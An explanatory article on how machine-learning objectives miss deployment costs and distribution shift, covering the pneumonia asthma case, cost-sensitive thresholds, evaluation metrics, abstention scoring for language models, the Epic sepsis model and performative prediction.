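# Deployment costs and distribution shift in machine-learning objectives

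## What training and test scores measure, and what they leave out

Machine learning fits predictive rules to data instead of having people write them by hand. Supervised learning, its standard form, starts with examples that pair a description of a case with the right answer, such as a patient's age, pulse and blood tests with whether the patient died, or the words of an email with whether it was spam. A learning procedure searches a family of candidate rules for one whose answers agree closely with the recorded ones. The chosen rule is called a model, and developers judge it mostly by its average error on further examples of the same kind. This average doesn't account for the consequences of each error once somebody acts on it (the deployment cost), or for any difference between the cases in the data and the cases the model will be used on (distribution shift).

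### Loss, risk and the held-out test

Write x for the description of a case, y for the true answer and f(x) for the model's prediction. A loss, ℓ(f(x), y), is a number that scores one prediction against the true answer. For yes-or-no questions the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training looks for the model with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

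training loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average is the objective, the quantity that the procedure minimises. A low value proves little by itself, because a flexible enough model can memorise its examples. Developers therefore use a held-out test, in which they set some examples aside before training and score the finished model on those.

What they would like to know is the risk, the average loss over the whole distribution D from which cases come:

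R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

Nobody can compute the risk directly, since nobody has all the cases. The held-out average estimates it, assuming the cases are independent draws from one distribution. The estimate holds in deployment only if the cases there come from that distribution too. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes the usual practice, in which developers randomly split one body of examples into training and test sets. The random split makes the two sets alike, but it does nothing to make later cases resemble them.

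If the assumption holds and nobody has used the test cases to build the model, the test score estimates the model's average loss over a long run of new cases from D, and the likely error of that estimate can be calculated. If a model errs on a fraction p of m test cases, a 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is roughly p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/m). A model that errs on 10% of 4,352 test cases has an interval from about 9.1% to 10.9%, and four times as many cases would halve the width. The estimate applies only to cases from D, and it is only an average, so a model can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of cases and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy.

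### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment is far cheaper, and more comfortable for people with mild illness. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. The researchers randomly assigned 9,847 patients to the training set and the remaining 4,352 to the test set. The eight learning methods they tested could use up to 46 findings on each patient, including age, blood chemistry, chest X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma.

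All eight models did well on the held-out test. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died, and the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. To check for the effect of chance, the team repeated the random split ten more times for the neural network (a model made of many simple units joined by adjustable weights). They found slightly more errors than on the original test set and attributed the difference to a lucky draw of test cases. They also warned that they had used the test cases in choosing variables for one model, a logistic regression, which might have inflated its score.

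None of these checks revealed the asthma problem. One of the eight methods produced if-then rules that a doctor could read. Caruana had been on the original team, and two decades later his paper with Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), reported that this method had learned a surprising rule from one of the pneumonia datasets: patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying of pneumonia than patients in general.

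The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death is medically backwards, but it was true of the records. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A procedure that minimises average error will use any such regularity. The held-out patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so the rule could be expected to hold for them too. A larger test set of the same kind would have made the score more precise, but no less misleading.

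Deployment would have made the rule false. The project wanted advice on whom to admit, and for a low-risk patient the plan was antibiotics at home and a call if there was no improvement, as Caruana (2017) summarised it in slides for a later talk. To label an asthmatic patient low-risk is thus to withdraw the intensive care that had kept the risk low. In symbols, the records support an estimate of

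P(death | x, the care hospitals usually gave patients like x)

while the decision turns on

P(death | x, treatment at home).

In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home, though they knew the two probabilities were different quantities. Asthma is a counterexample. Records that covered only inpatients could not reveal this, and a trial that sent severely ill people home at random would have been unethical. The team suggested a trial that would randomise doctors instead, giving only some of them the model's advice. They wrote that high predictive accuracy was likely to be necessary but not sufficient for a useful decision aid.

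The discovery also led the team to reject the neural networks, even though these were the most accurate models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the networks and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, and a lead of about 0.02 for the networks on the other. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had surely found it too, somewhere among hundreds of weights. They knew several ways to repair that fault, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about faults nobody had spotted. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might rate them as low-risk and lead doctors to send them home. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma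 lowers risk, but that error was in a single weight that anyone could change.

Choosing logistic regression over the neural network probably gave up less accuracy than their scores of 0.77 and 0.86 suggest. Those scores match the ones in a follow-up by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. There, logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on all 1,601 cases but 0.829 when trained on only 800, a drop that may have come from the way it selected variables. Five other models were statistically indistinguishable from the best network, including a set of 35 readable rules that scored 0.851.

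In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records, with the original split, and fitted a more flexible kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one finding and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair, so a doctor can see how much risk each term adds or subtracts. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above both logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a method that averages many decision trees. Its asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s. An expert can set that term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the team suspected the same cause. The heart-rate curve showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the database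 coded both normal and unmeasured values as zero.

The refit confirms that asthma was associated with survival in these records. The explanation that intensive care caused this rests on the team's own account. The 2015 paper includes no treatment data to support it, and the 1997 paper lists asthma only as an input. Later retellings, such as Sankaran (2024), *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, add no independent evidence. The danger does not depend on the exact mechanism, though, because any treatment that prevents deaths produces the same reversal if following the model's advice would take it away.

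### Costs, changes and situations

Three separate things were missing from the pneumonia scores, and a remedy for one would have left the others in place.

The loss gave every error the same weight, so a death among patients labelled low-risk counted the same as an unnecessary admission. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports the effect of changing these weights, measured on the same 4,352 test patients. With equal weights, the rule learner classified 89.9% of patients correctly by labelling 98.9% of them low-risk. Labelling everybody low-risk would have scored 89.6%. Of the 451 patients who died, 422 were in the low-risk group. The clinicians wanted a low-risk group in which about 1% died. Counting a missed death thirty times as heavily as an unnecessary admission produced a rule set that achieved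 this, with an accuracy of 44.6%.

But better weights would not have removed the asthma rule. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, so a model trained with a heavy penalty for missed deaths would still put them in the low-risk group. The problem was that the data reflected only one way of treating patients, which the model was meant to change. Lipton also interprets the case this way, arguing that using a model can change its environment and so invalidate its predictions.

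Outpatient records help only in part. The 2005 follow-up by Cooper and colleagues covered patients treated at home as well as in hospital. Their best network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients. Five of those 394 had a dire outcome (death, a severe complication or certain emergency admissions to intensive care). But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home. The estimate that the model could save American health care about $1.5 billion a year assumed they would have fared the same at home as in hospital. It also assumed that emergency departments across the country resembled the few institutions in the data, that doctors would heed the predictions, and that relying on the predictions would not erode doctors' own skills. Cooper and colleagues wrote that these assumptions almost certainly do not hold exactly.

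A test can also omit whole groups of patients. The 1997 study excluded anyone under 18, patients with a known HIV infection and people who had been in hospital within the previous week, which was sensible for a study of ordinary pneumonia. A test set drawn from the same records contains none of these patients, so its score doesn't measure how well the model does on them, even if hospital practice never changes and every error has the right weight. The problem is milder for pregnant women. Some may well have been in the test set, but if there were few, a serious error about them would hardly have changed the average.

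### Mismatch and incompleteness

In the pneumonia project, people asked to read the model because they did not trust its score to cover everything they cared about. Lipton argues more generally that demand for interpretability arises when the formal objective of supervised learning, performance on a test set, does not match the real-world costs of deployment. The common metrics require only predictions and true answers, and developers can compute them for any supervised model. If people also want an interpretation, he reasons, then predictions and the scores computed from them must leave out something they want. Sometimes the goal is hard to quantify. An employer who uses a hiring algorithm, for example, cares about productivity, ethics and legality, but can typically optimise only productivity directly. In other cases, the conditions of use differ from those of training. Lipton holds that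 interpretations serve the objectives that people consider important but struggle to model formally.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of a problem leaves out something that matters, so the problem cannot be fully optimised or evaluated. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason about formally, as when they estimate a missile's position from several sensors. Their example of incompleteness is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment, an omission that error bars on the cholesterol prediction would not reflect.

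The confidence intervals around the pneumonia study's error rates reflected uncertainty, and data from more patients would have narrowed them. The study's formal problem was also incomplete because it left out the effect of sending an asthmatic patient home, which more inpatient records would not have supplied. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose explanation as one way to make the effects of such gaps visible, but they do not ask for it everywhere. They note that postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance run without explanations, either because unacceptable results have no significant consequences or because people trust the system after long study and use.

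## Putting known error costs into the objective

If the cost of each error is known, it is easy to account for in the objective. A standard method from decision theory takes a table of costs and a probability for each case and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

### The cost matrix and the threshold rule

A cost matrix lists the cost of every combination of action and truth. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient faces four of them:

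| | Patient is healthy | Patient is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat | C₀₀ | C₀₁ (missed case) |
| Treat | C₁₀ (false alarm) | C₁₁ |

If the patient is ill with probability p, the expected cost of treating is (1 − p)C₁₀ + pC₁₁, and the expected cost of not treating is (1 − p)C₀₀ + pC₀₁. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold above which treating is cheaper:

p* = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / [(C₁₀ − C₀₀) + (C₀₁ − C₁₁)]

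The threshold depends on only two quantities: F, how much worse a false alarm is than leaving a healthy patient alone, and M, how much worse a missed case is than treating an ill patient. It equals F/(F + M), which is the cost ratio c. If M is 20 and F is 1, c is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the doctor should treat a patient who is 95% likely to be healthy. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) describes the essence of cost-sensitive decisions as the fact that the best action can be one that suits the less probable state of affairs. He also requires F and M to be positive. If only one of them is, the same action is best for every patient, so no model is needed.

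The costs can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a card payment gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent, because refusal may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 if it was legitimate, because the customer is annoyed. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment once the probability of fraud passes 23%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%.

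Cost tables are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticises the costs published with a well-known German credit dataset: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. A refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The published table counts lost profit when the bank turns away a good customer, but no profit when it accepts one. With one customer of each of the four kinds, the bank loses 4 units, and with four borrowers who repay, it gains 4. The difference is 8, but the published costs give 6. The mistake distorts comparisons between groups with different shares of good borrowers. It doesn't change which of two models is cheaper on the same applicants, or who gets a loan, since the corrected table also gives a threshold of 1/6. Elkan advises counting gains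 and losses from the position before the decision.

The threshold rule also needs calibrated probabilities. For example, 5% of the patients to whom the model assigns a 5% probability of illness should be ill. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove that for a calibrated model, the threshold τ with the lowest cost equals c. A fraction τ of patients with a score of τ are ill, so the average cost per patient is (1 − τ)F if they are treated and τM if they are not. These costs are equal when τ = c.

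Many models are not calibrated. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent within each class, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. It still often ranks cases correctly, so Elkan suggests finding the best threshold by trying different ones on data. Developers who don't set a threshold usually get one half. That is the default in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, and scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* calls it "most likely not optimal".

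### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 100 of them are ill. A missed case costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1. The clinic can use model A, model B, or no model.

| Policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 20 | 94% | 820 |
| Model B | 10 | 150 | 84% | 350 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 |
| Treat nobody | 100 | 0 | 90% | 2,000 |

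Model A is ten percentage points more accurate than model B, but its errors cost more than twice as much, and it is only slightly better than treating everyone. Calibration wouldn't guarantee a better result, because a model that gave all 1,000 patients a 10% probability would be perfectly calibrated, and the threshold rule would then treat them all.

The clinic doesn't need to know the costs exactly. If a missed case costs as much as k false alarms, A costs 40k + 20 and B costs 10k + 150, so B costs less than A whenever k is above about 4.3. Treating everyone costs less than B only when k is above 75. Doctors who disagree about whether k is 10 or 50 would therefore still choose B.

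A and B could be the same model with different thresholds. B treats 240 patients and A treats 80. If A's 80 are among B's 240, then 30 of the 160 patients treated only by B are ill, or about 19%. That is far above the 4.8% at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so A's threshold is too high.

Costs can also be applied during training, as when the Pittsburgh researchers counted a missed death thirty times as heavily as an unnecessary admission. For a learner with a built-in threshold of one half, Elkan shows that the exact correction is to multiply the number or weight of the negative examples by c/(1 − c), which is 1/20 for the clinic. But he argues that this does little for some standard methods. A Bayesian learner models each class separately, so changing the proportions of the classes alters only its estimate of how common each one is. Decision trees also grow in much the same way whatever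 the proportions, although later pruning is very sensitive to them. Elkan therefore recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, through the threshold.

### The costs behind common metrics

A developer who picks a model by its score on some metric has also made a choice about costs, whether or not anyone discussed them. Flores and colleagues show this by writing the metrics in terms of one quantity, the regret. For n cases it is

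R(c) = c × (false alarms / n) + (1 − c) × (missed cases / n)

which is the average cost of a model's errors when F and M add up to 1.

Accuracy equals 1 − 2R(1/2), so ranking models by accuracy treats the two types of error as equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.

Net benefit uses a single cost ratio too, but the evaluator chooses it:

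net benefit = (ill patients treated / n) − (false alarms / n) × c/(1 − c)

At c = 1/21, the net benefit is 0.059 for model A, 0.0825 for model B and 0.055 for treating everyone. The difference between B and A is equivalent to treating 23.5 more ill patients per thousand with no extra false alarms.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. It takes in every cost ratio at once. Consider an ill patient to whom the model gives probability s. A doctor following the threshold rule misses this patient at every c above s, and each miss costs 1 − c. Adding up those costs over all c from s to 1 gives (1 − s)²/2, which is half the squared error. For a healthy patient, the false alarms occur at every c below s and add up to s²/2. The Brier score is therefore twice the regret averaged evenly over all cost ratios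 from 0 to 1. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 in their main theorem, though it appears in their appendix.)

Weighting each cost ratio c by 1/(c(1 − c)) in the same sum gives log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. A ratio of 1/100 then counts about 25 times as much as a ratio of 1/2. This suits problems where one kind of error is far worse than the other, and it heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to something that then happens.

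AUC, which featured in the pneumonia comparisons, depends only on how a model ranks cases. That makes sense if a hospital has a limited but varying number of intensive-care beds and must give them to the patients at highest risk. AUC is harder to justify when each patient's treatment is a separate decision. Flores and colleagues build on the statistician David Hand's (2009) result that, for a calibrated model, AUC averages regret over cost ratios distributed like the model's own scores. The weight on a missed cancer then depends on the probabilities the model produces, so a comparison of two models can use different cost assumptions for each.

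### Decision curves and the Brier score

Medical statisticians have disagreed about whether an average across all cost ratios helps doctors. Many of them prefer decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It plots each model's net benefit against the threshold, so readers can look at the thresholds they might use. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argued that the Brier score is a poor guide to clinical value because most of the average comes from cost ratios no clinician would accept. A doctor might set the threshold for a biopsy somewhere between a 5% and a 20% probability of cancer. That range covers only 15% of the cost ratios in the Brier score, which weights all ratios equally, including 0.9, at which a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed cancer.

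Flores and colleagues accept this objection to the range but defend the averaging. At any single cost ratio, they show, net benefit and regret carry the same information:

net benefit = (share of patients who are ill) − R(c)/(1 − c)

A fair rival to a decision curve read between 5% and 20% would thus be regret averaged over that interval. Their bounded Brier score computes this for any interval from a to b:

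average regret = [mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a))

Here clip raises any number below a to a and lowers any number above b to b. With bounds of 5% and 20%, predictions of 1% and 3% count the same, as they should, because nobody with a treatment threshold in that range would treat either patient.

An average of net benefit along the curve is hard to interpret because the unit changes. Net benefit counts every ill patient treated as 1, but patients can gain different amounts from treatment. Prostate cancer patients, for example, may agree on the value of survival and disagree about how bad the side effects are, and those who mind them more gain less from treatment. Regret keeps the harm of untreated disease fixed and lets the burden of treatment vary, so averaging it over patients with different preferences has a clear meaning.

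The range of cost ratios considered can reverse the ranking of models. Guidelines for giving tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer have used risk thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models on American screening data, one of which they had altered during training to concentrate on a 2% threshold. Over all cost ratios, the altered model was clearly the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, with a bounded score about 18% lower than theirs. The comparison used a single dataset, and all four models separated patients poorly, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61. Still, the result qualifies Elkan's advice to leave training alone, because changing the training improved predictions in the range of thresholds that the guidelines use.

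When Flores and colleagues reran the comparisons from the 2017 paper, the bounded score ranked the models much as net benefit at 5% did. The mathematical part of the dispute looks settled, but clinicians and patients still have to choose the interval and judge whether every ratio inside it deserves equal weight. The method also assumes that treatment costs the same whether or not the patient is ill, and that the share of ill patients is the same in testing and in use.

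### Which metrics researchers report

To find out how researchers evaluate binary (yes-or-no) classifiers, Flores and colleagues collected 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning in general), FAccT (fairness and accountability), and CHIL (health). They gave the extracted text of each paper to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, and prompted it to decide whether the paper had a binary classifier and experiments, quote the evidence, and list the metrics in a fixed format.

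Among the papers with a binary classifier, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL only 33.6% did, and 78.8% reported AUC. The area under the precision-recall curve, a related ranking measure, appeared in 8.7% of these papers at ICML, 2.9% at FAccT and 27.7% at CHIL. The Brier score and log loss were rare, at under 15%.

The figures for accuracy and AUC are more trustworthy than the one for the Brier score. The researchers prompted Haiku to look for the Brier score and net benefit, but the list of metrics allowed in its final summary included neither, so some papers that used them may have gone uncounted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, confirmed the general pattern, but it reread only the papers in which Haiku had already found a binary classifier, so it could not recover any that Haiku had missed. The researchers also checked a few papers by hand and found the reports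 of accuracy and AUC reliable, while precision and recall sometimes required judgement.

Reporting accuracy can be reasonable. Many conference papers compare learning methods on public datasets with no particular use in mind, so there is no correct cost ratio. Accuracy becomes a problem when someone relies on it to choose a model for a clinic or a court.

### The option to abstain

So far the model has had to answer every case, but often it could pass a hard one to a person. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on character-recognition machines in the 1950s, showed how to decide when it should. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0 and handing over the case costs d. If the model's best answer is right with probability q, answering costs 1 − q on average. Under Chow's rule, the model should therefore answer when q is above 1 − d and hand over the case otherwise. If a handover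 costs a tenth as much as an error, the model should answer only when its best answer has more than a 90% chance of being right.

If the clinic can also refer patients to a specialist at a cost of 0.5, the single treatment threshold becomes a band. For a patient whose probability of illness is p, treating costs 1 − p on average and not treating costs 20p, so referral has the lowest average cost when p is between 2.5% and 50%. The 0.5 has to cover everything that follows a referral, including the delay and the specialist's mistakes.

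### Grading that rewards guessing

Language models can abstain by answering "I don't know", but most tests give them no credit for doing so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why the models keep stating plausible falsehoods. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score below an otherwise fair answer that contained a falsehood.

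When answers are marked only right or wrong, abstaining scores zero, while a guess with any chance of being right scores more than zero on average, so guessing is always the better policy, however unsure the model is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being correct, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, made far fewer errors.

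The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for wrong answers. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability q expects q − k(1 − q) points from answering, which is positive when q/(1 − q) is greater than k. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set

k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 for t = 0.75. The same factor multiplies false alarms in net benefit, because this score is net benefit with answering as the action and t as the cost ratio.

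Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in some school examinations, but stating the penalty in the question itself is new. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on the value the examiner chose. A model that is told the penalty can in principle adapt to any value.

In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple method for reducing false answers: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, this method cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. With the scoring rule stated, it improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. When the penalty was zero, abstaining could not help, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its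 two answers instead.

The experiment supports the claim about incentives, because the new marking rewards a technique that the old marking discourages. It does not show that developers who adopted the new marking would produce more truthful models. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the double-answer method all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

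Other researchers have applied similar rules with very different numbers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes a study of 11 frontier models with penalties as high as 100 points. At that penalty, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. The prompts in *I-CALM* (2026) give 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, so the break-even point is 70% confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rescales Kalai's rule so that, at a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

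Such a rule gives a model an incentive to abstain, but it doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes. Training can make these estimates worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. Even a model with a usable estimate may not act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compared models' decisions with their stated confidence at various penalties, and found that the models still gave wrong answers when the penalty for an error far outweighed the reward for being right.

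Researchers also disagree about whether one model can follow every threshold. Kalai and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a single model might be best at all of them, as long as the threshold is explicit. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which pursues that goal, describes an earlier attempt that varied the threshold during training and failed. The researchers who made that attempt attributed the failure to noise from the varying targets. Another group has argued that a model of limited capacity can't optimise for every penalty at once. If noise caused the failure, better training methods could solve the problem, but a limit on capacity would force developers to choose which penalties to optimise for.

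Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a single penalty treats all wrong answers alike. Inventing a lift's weight limit does more harm than inventing an acronym's meaning, and overstating that limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student revise. Ideally, they would set each penalty by the harm an error is likely to do, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They settle for thresholds visible to everyone, even if somewhat arbitrary.

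## Costs that are hard to write down

Some other systems, like language models, make errors that are hard to assign costs to. The threshold rule requires a table of costs, and a cost may be missing from it for at least six reasons.

### Why costs are missing

Sometimes nobody has measured the cost. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits, but they did not design the study to test whether the alerts prevent deaths.

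People may also disagree about what to count. When Epic assessed the first version of its sepsis prediction tool, it used billing codes to define sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on an outside evaluation considered that definition imprecise and not the one that matters clinically to health systems or patients.

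Other costs fall on people who have no say in the objective. Lipton mentions models that forecast crime to help police decide where to send officers. Such a model may be accurate and still lead to over-policing in some neighbourhoods, and the forecast error doesn't include the harm to residents.

Reducing one cost can raise another. A lender can recalibrate its loan-default model every year, adjusting the predicted probabilities to match recent outcomes. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) found that this made the probabilities more accurate on average but the model's reliability more variable from year to year. That variability can be expensive for a lender, because risk committees and regulators may have to approve new cut-offs.

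The cost of a false alarm often depends on how staff respond to it, which a developer can't learn from the test data. A false sepsis alert does little harm if it prompts a quick check by a nurse, but more if it leads to unnecessary antibiotics. After many false alerts, staff may also start to ignore the true ones.

Finally, using a model can change the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges an applicant more interest because its model rates him a bad risk. The higher payments make him more likely to default.

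### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model, a logistic regression, in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, reports that in this study the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, in 1,000 hospitalisations with 70 cases of sepsis, the model would catch 23, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations of the model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

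The second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. In the 2026 evaluation it had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems and outperformed the first version at every one. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged turned out to have sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours.

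Whether 35 alerts per case is too many depends on costs that the AUC leaves out. Acting on every alert is better than acting on none only if a missed case is more than 34 times as costly as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues counted the alerts but did not measure the staff time or unnecessary treatment that followed.

The model also gives no usable warning for some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four sites began during this period, and the evaluation excluded them. At the site with 30%, if the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it gives advance warning of only about 42% of all cases.

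Even the labels may depend on the model. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if organ function worsened around the time a clinician suspected infection, and they treated orders for a culture and antibiotics as the sign of suspicion. But an alert can prompt a clinician to place those orders, which helps make the alert look correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They note that the recorded sepsis rate did not change significantly after the switch, and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the first version. That makes a large new effect unlikely, but it doesn't show how many orders either version's alerts prompted.

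### When the model changes what it predicts

Perdomo and colleagues call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they are about. Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using the model. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where Z is a case together with its outcome. Ordinary risk keeps the distribution fixed while the developer compares models. Here each model brings its own distribution, so θ appears twice.

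A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the distribution it produces, so that retraining on that distribution gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased-coin example to show that these can be different models.

The same mathematics applies to a simplified bank. Suppose that before the bank uses a model, 70% of its high-risk applicants and 30% of its low-risk applicants default. The model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second. The bank uses these predictions to set interest rates, which raises the true default rate by 0.2θ in the first group and lowers it by 0.2θ in the second. The average squared error is then 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

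| Model | θ | Predicted default rate, high-risk group | Actual rate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old data | 0.200 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The model fitted to the old data is out of date as soon as the bank uses it. Each retraining sets the new θ to 0.2 plus a fifth of the old one, which gives 0.24, 0.248, 0.2496 and so approaches the stable value of 0.25, where the predictions match the outcomes. The optimal model has a smaller squared error than the stable one even though it exaggerates the risk, because the exaggeration pushes the two groups further apart and makes defaults easier to predict. It also causes more high-risk applicants to default. Performative risk accounts for the model's effect on the data, but if the loss is squared error, it does not include the harm to those applicants.

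Retraining doesn't always settle down like this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least γ. It must be β-smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the model or the data. And the distribution must not react too strongly to the model:

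W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖, with ε < γ/β

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. When the conditions hold, each retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If any of the three conditions fails, convergence is not guaranteed, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points to problems when D(θ) jumps. A bank with a fixed cut-off could face such a jump if many applicants sat just below it, since a slight change in the model would cause the bank to refuse all these applicants when it had accepted them before. The conditions also exclude most neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates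 the problem for these networks by making the distribution depend on their predictions instead of their weights.

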